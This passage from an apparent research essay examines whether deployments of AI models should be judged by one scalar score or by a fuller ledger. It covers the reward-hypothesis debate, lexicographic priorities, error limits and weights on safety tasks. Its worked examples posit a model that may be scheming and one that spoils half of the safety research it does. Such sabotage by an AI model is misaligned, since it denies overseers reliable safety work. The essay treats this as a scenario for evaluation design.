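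The paper also proves that an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can do better than one acting without information, even if its objective contains very little information about what people want. This makes modest use of an imperfect score look reasonable. The paper therefore gives good reason not to make V the fixed goal of a very powerful model, but little reason not to report V.

### The dispute over scalar rewards

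In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is usually a scalar, which is a single number, rather than a vector, which is a list of numbers. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that maximising such a reward in a rich environment could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. Their best-known example is AlphaZero, which learned sophisticated Go strategies from a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. They add that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, as well as attitudes to risk.

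Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted combinations can't select every reasonable compromise. Plan C, which is on the Pareto frontier but wasn't selected at any probability of scheming, is an example. They also point out that no scalar can represent a lexicographic ordering, in which one objective always takes priority and the other only breaks ties.

The impossibility result applies when differences in S can be arbitrarily small, but nobody measures S that precisely when scoring deployments. Suppose a company always puts S first, measures both scores in whole units, and has U between 0 and 1,000. It can rank plans by 1,001 × S + U, because one more unit of S outweighs any possible difference in U.

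Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask exactly when a scalar reward can represent a goal. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories. Four of their conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility:

- Completeness means that any two options can be compared, even if the result is indifference.
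- Transitivity rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.
- Independence means that a preference between A and B stays the same when each is mixed with the same chance of C.
- Continuity means that if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A fifth condition, about time, makes it possible to reward each step without looking back at the whole history. Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward exists if and only if all five conditions hold.

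A limit on errors can break independence. Suppose the company wants the highest V but will not accept more than 100 expected believed errors. It rejects the deployment with 2,000 tasks, which has 200 expected errors, and chooses the one with 1,000 tasks, which has 50. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the company uses one of these deployments or the heavily checked one, which has no believed errors and a V of 510. The gamble with the larger deployment has an expected V of 605 and 100 expected errors, while the gamble with the smaller one has an expected V of 510 and 25 expected errors. Both gambles meet the limit, so the company prefers the one with the larger deployment, although it rejected that deployment on its own.

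A defender of the single number can call this irrational, since what happens on heads shouldn't depend on what would have happened on tails. Someone who distrusts the estimate of h may still accept the inconsistency to avoid having to assign a value to errors. Bowling and colleagues identify the conditions under which a single number can represent a goal, but they don't show that every sensible goal must meet them.

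Risk aversion can violate the condition about time. In an example from the same paper, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses another 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its average total is 1.5. An agent that dislikes variance enough will instead choose the opposite of what it received, so that its total is always 1. The value of its choice therefore depends on what it received, which no fixed reward for that choice alone can express.

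*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that rewards can simply be added up only if preferences meet the standard axioms and a further condition called additivity. Otherwise, an agent may need a multiplier that changes how much later rewards count, as when ruin makes all later work worth nothing. Low-stakes deployments come close to meeting these conditions because single losses are small and the company is nearly indifferent to risk. In the wider dispute over scalar rewards, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends only that researchers recognise their limits and stay open to other ways of describing goals.

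### What to report besides the total

The simplest remedy is to print the ledger next to V, along with a breakdown by type of task and the assumed h. This takes almost no extra work if the evaluator has already collected the figures, and it lets people with different values calculate their own totals. But a company can then emphasize whichever figure looks best, so it should decide before the deployment which total it will use to choose between plans.

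Weights and limits change the decision itself. The table compares the model that spoils half of the safety research with two models that make mistakes at random:

| | Spoils half of safety research | Spoils 2.5% of all work | Spoils 5% of all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with equal values | 97.5% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Score if safety tasks are worth 20 each | 74.4% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Safety research done well | 50% | 97.5% | 95% |
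| Meets a 90% minimum for safety research | No | Yes | Yes |

If safety tasks and other tasks are valued equally, the model that spoils half of the safety research scores higher than the one that spoils 5% of everything. Any weight on safety tasks above about 2.1 reverses that ranking, so the company doesn't need to know whether a safety task is worth 5 units or 20 to rank these two models.

Researchers can also choose a weight that limits how much one score can compensate for another. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a study of AI search agents, combines a score for the answer with a score for finding useful information. Both run from 0 to 1, but the search score has a weight of only 0.25, so a perfect answer always beats a completely wrong one. The search score can still decide closer cases. An answer that scores 0.6 after a perfect search gets a total of 0.85 and beats one that scores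 0.8 after a useless search. The researchers tried several weights on saved runs to see how often each would reverse a ranking, and chose one without looking at the final evaluation scores. An evaluator of deployments could do the same with old ledgers.

A separate limit is better when the company can't agree on a weight but agrees that some result would be unacceptable. A constrained decision process in reinforcement learning works this way, with the agent maximising one expected total while keeping others within set limits. Bowling and colleagues cite a proof that such problems generally can't be reduced to a single weighted reward. The company should apply the limit to each deployment, since a limit on the average would permit the gamble with the coin. However, a limit treats 89.9% and 90.1% as completely different, although sampling error could easily turn one into the other.

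Since it is uncertain whether the model is scheming, p is better given as a range. If p is between 5% and 40%, plan A is worth between 76 and 97 units, and plan B between 82 and 89. These ranges overlap, but both plans use the same model, so they should be compared at the same value of p. Plan A is better by 8 units at 5%, the plans are equal at 25%, and plan B is better by 6 units at 40%. An evaluator can report the 25% switching point even if nobody agrees on p, and can do the same for h.
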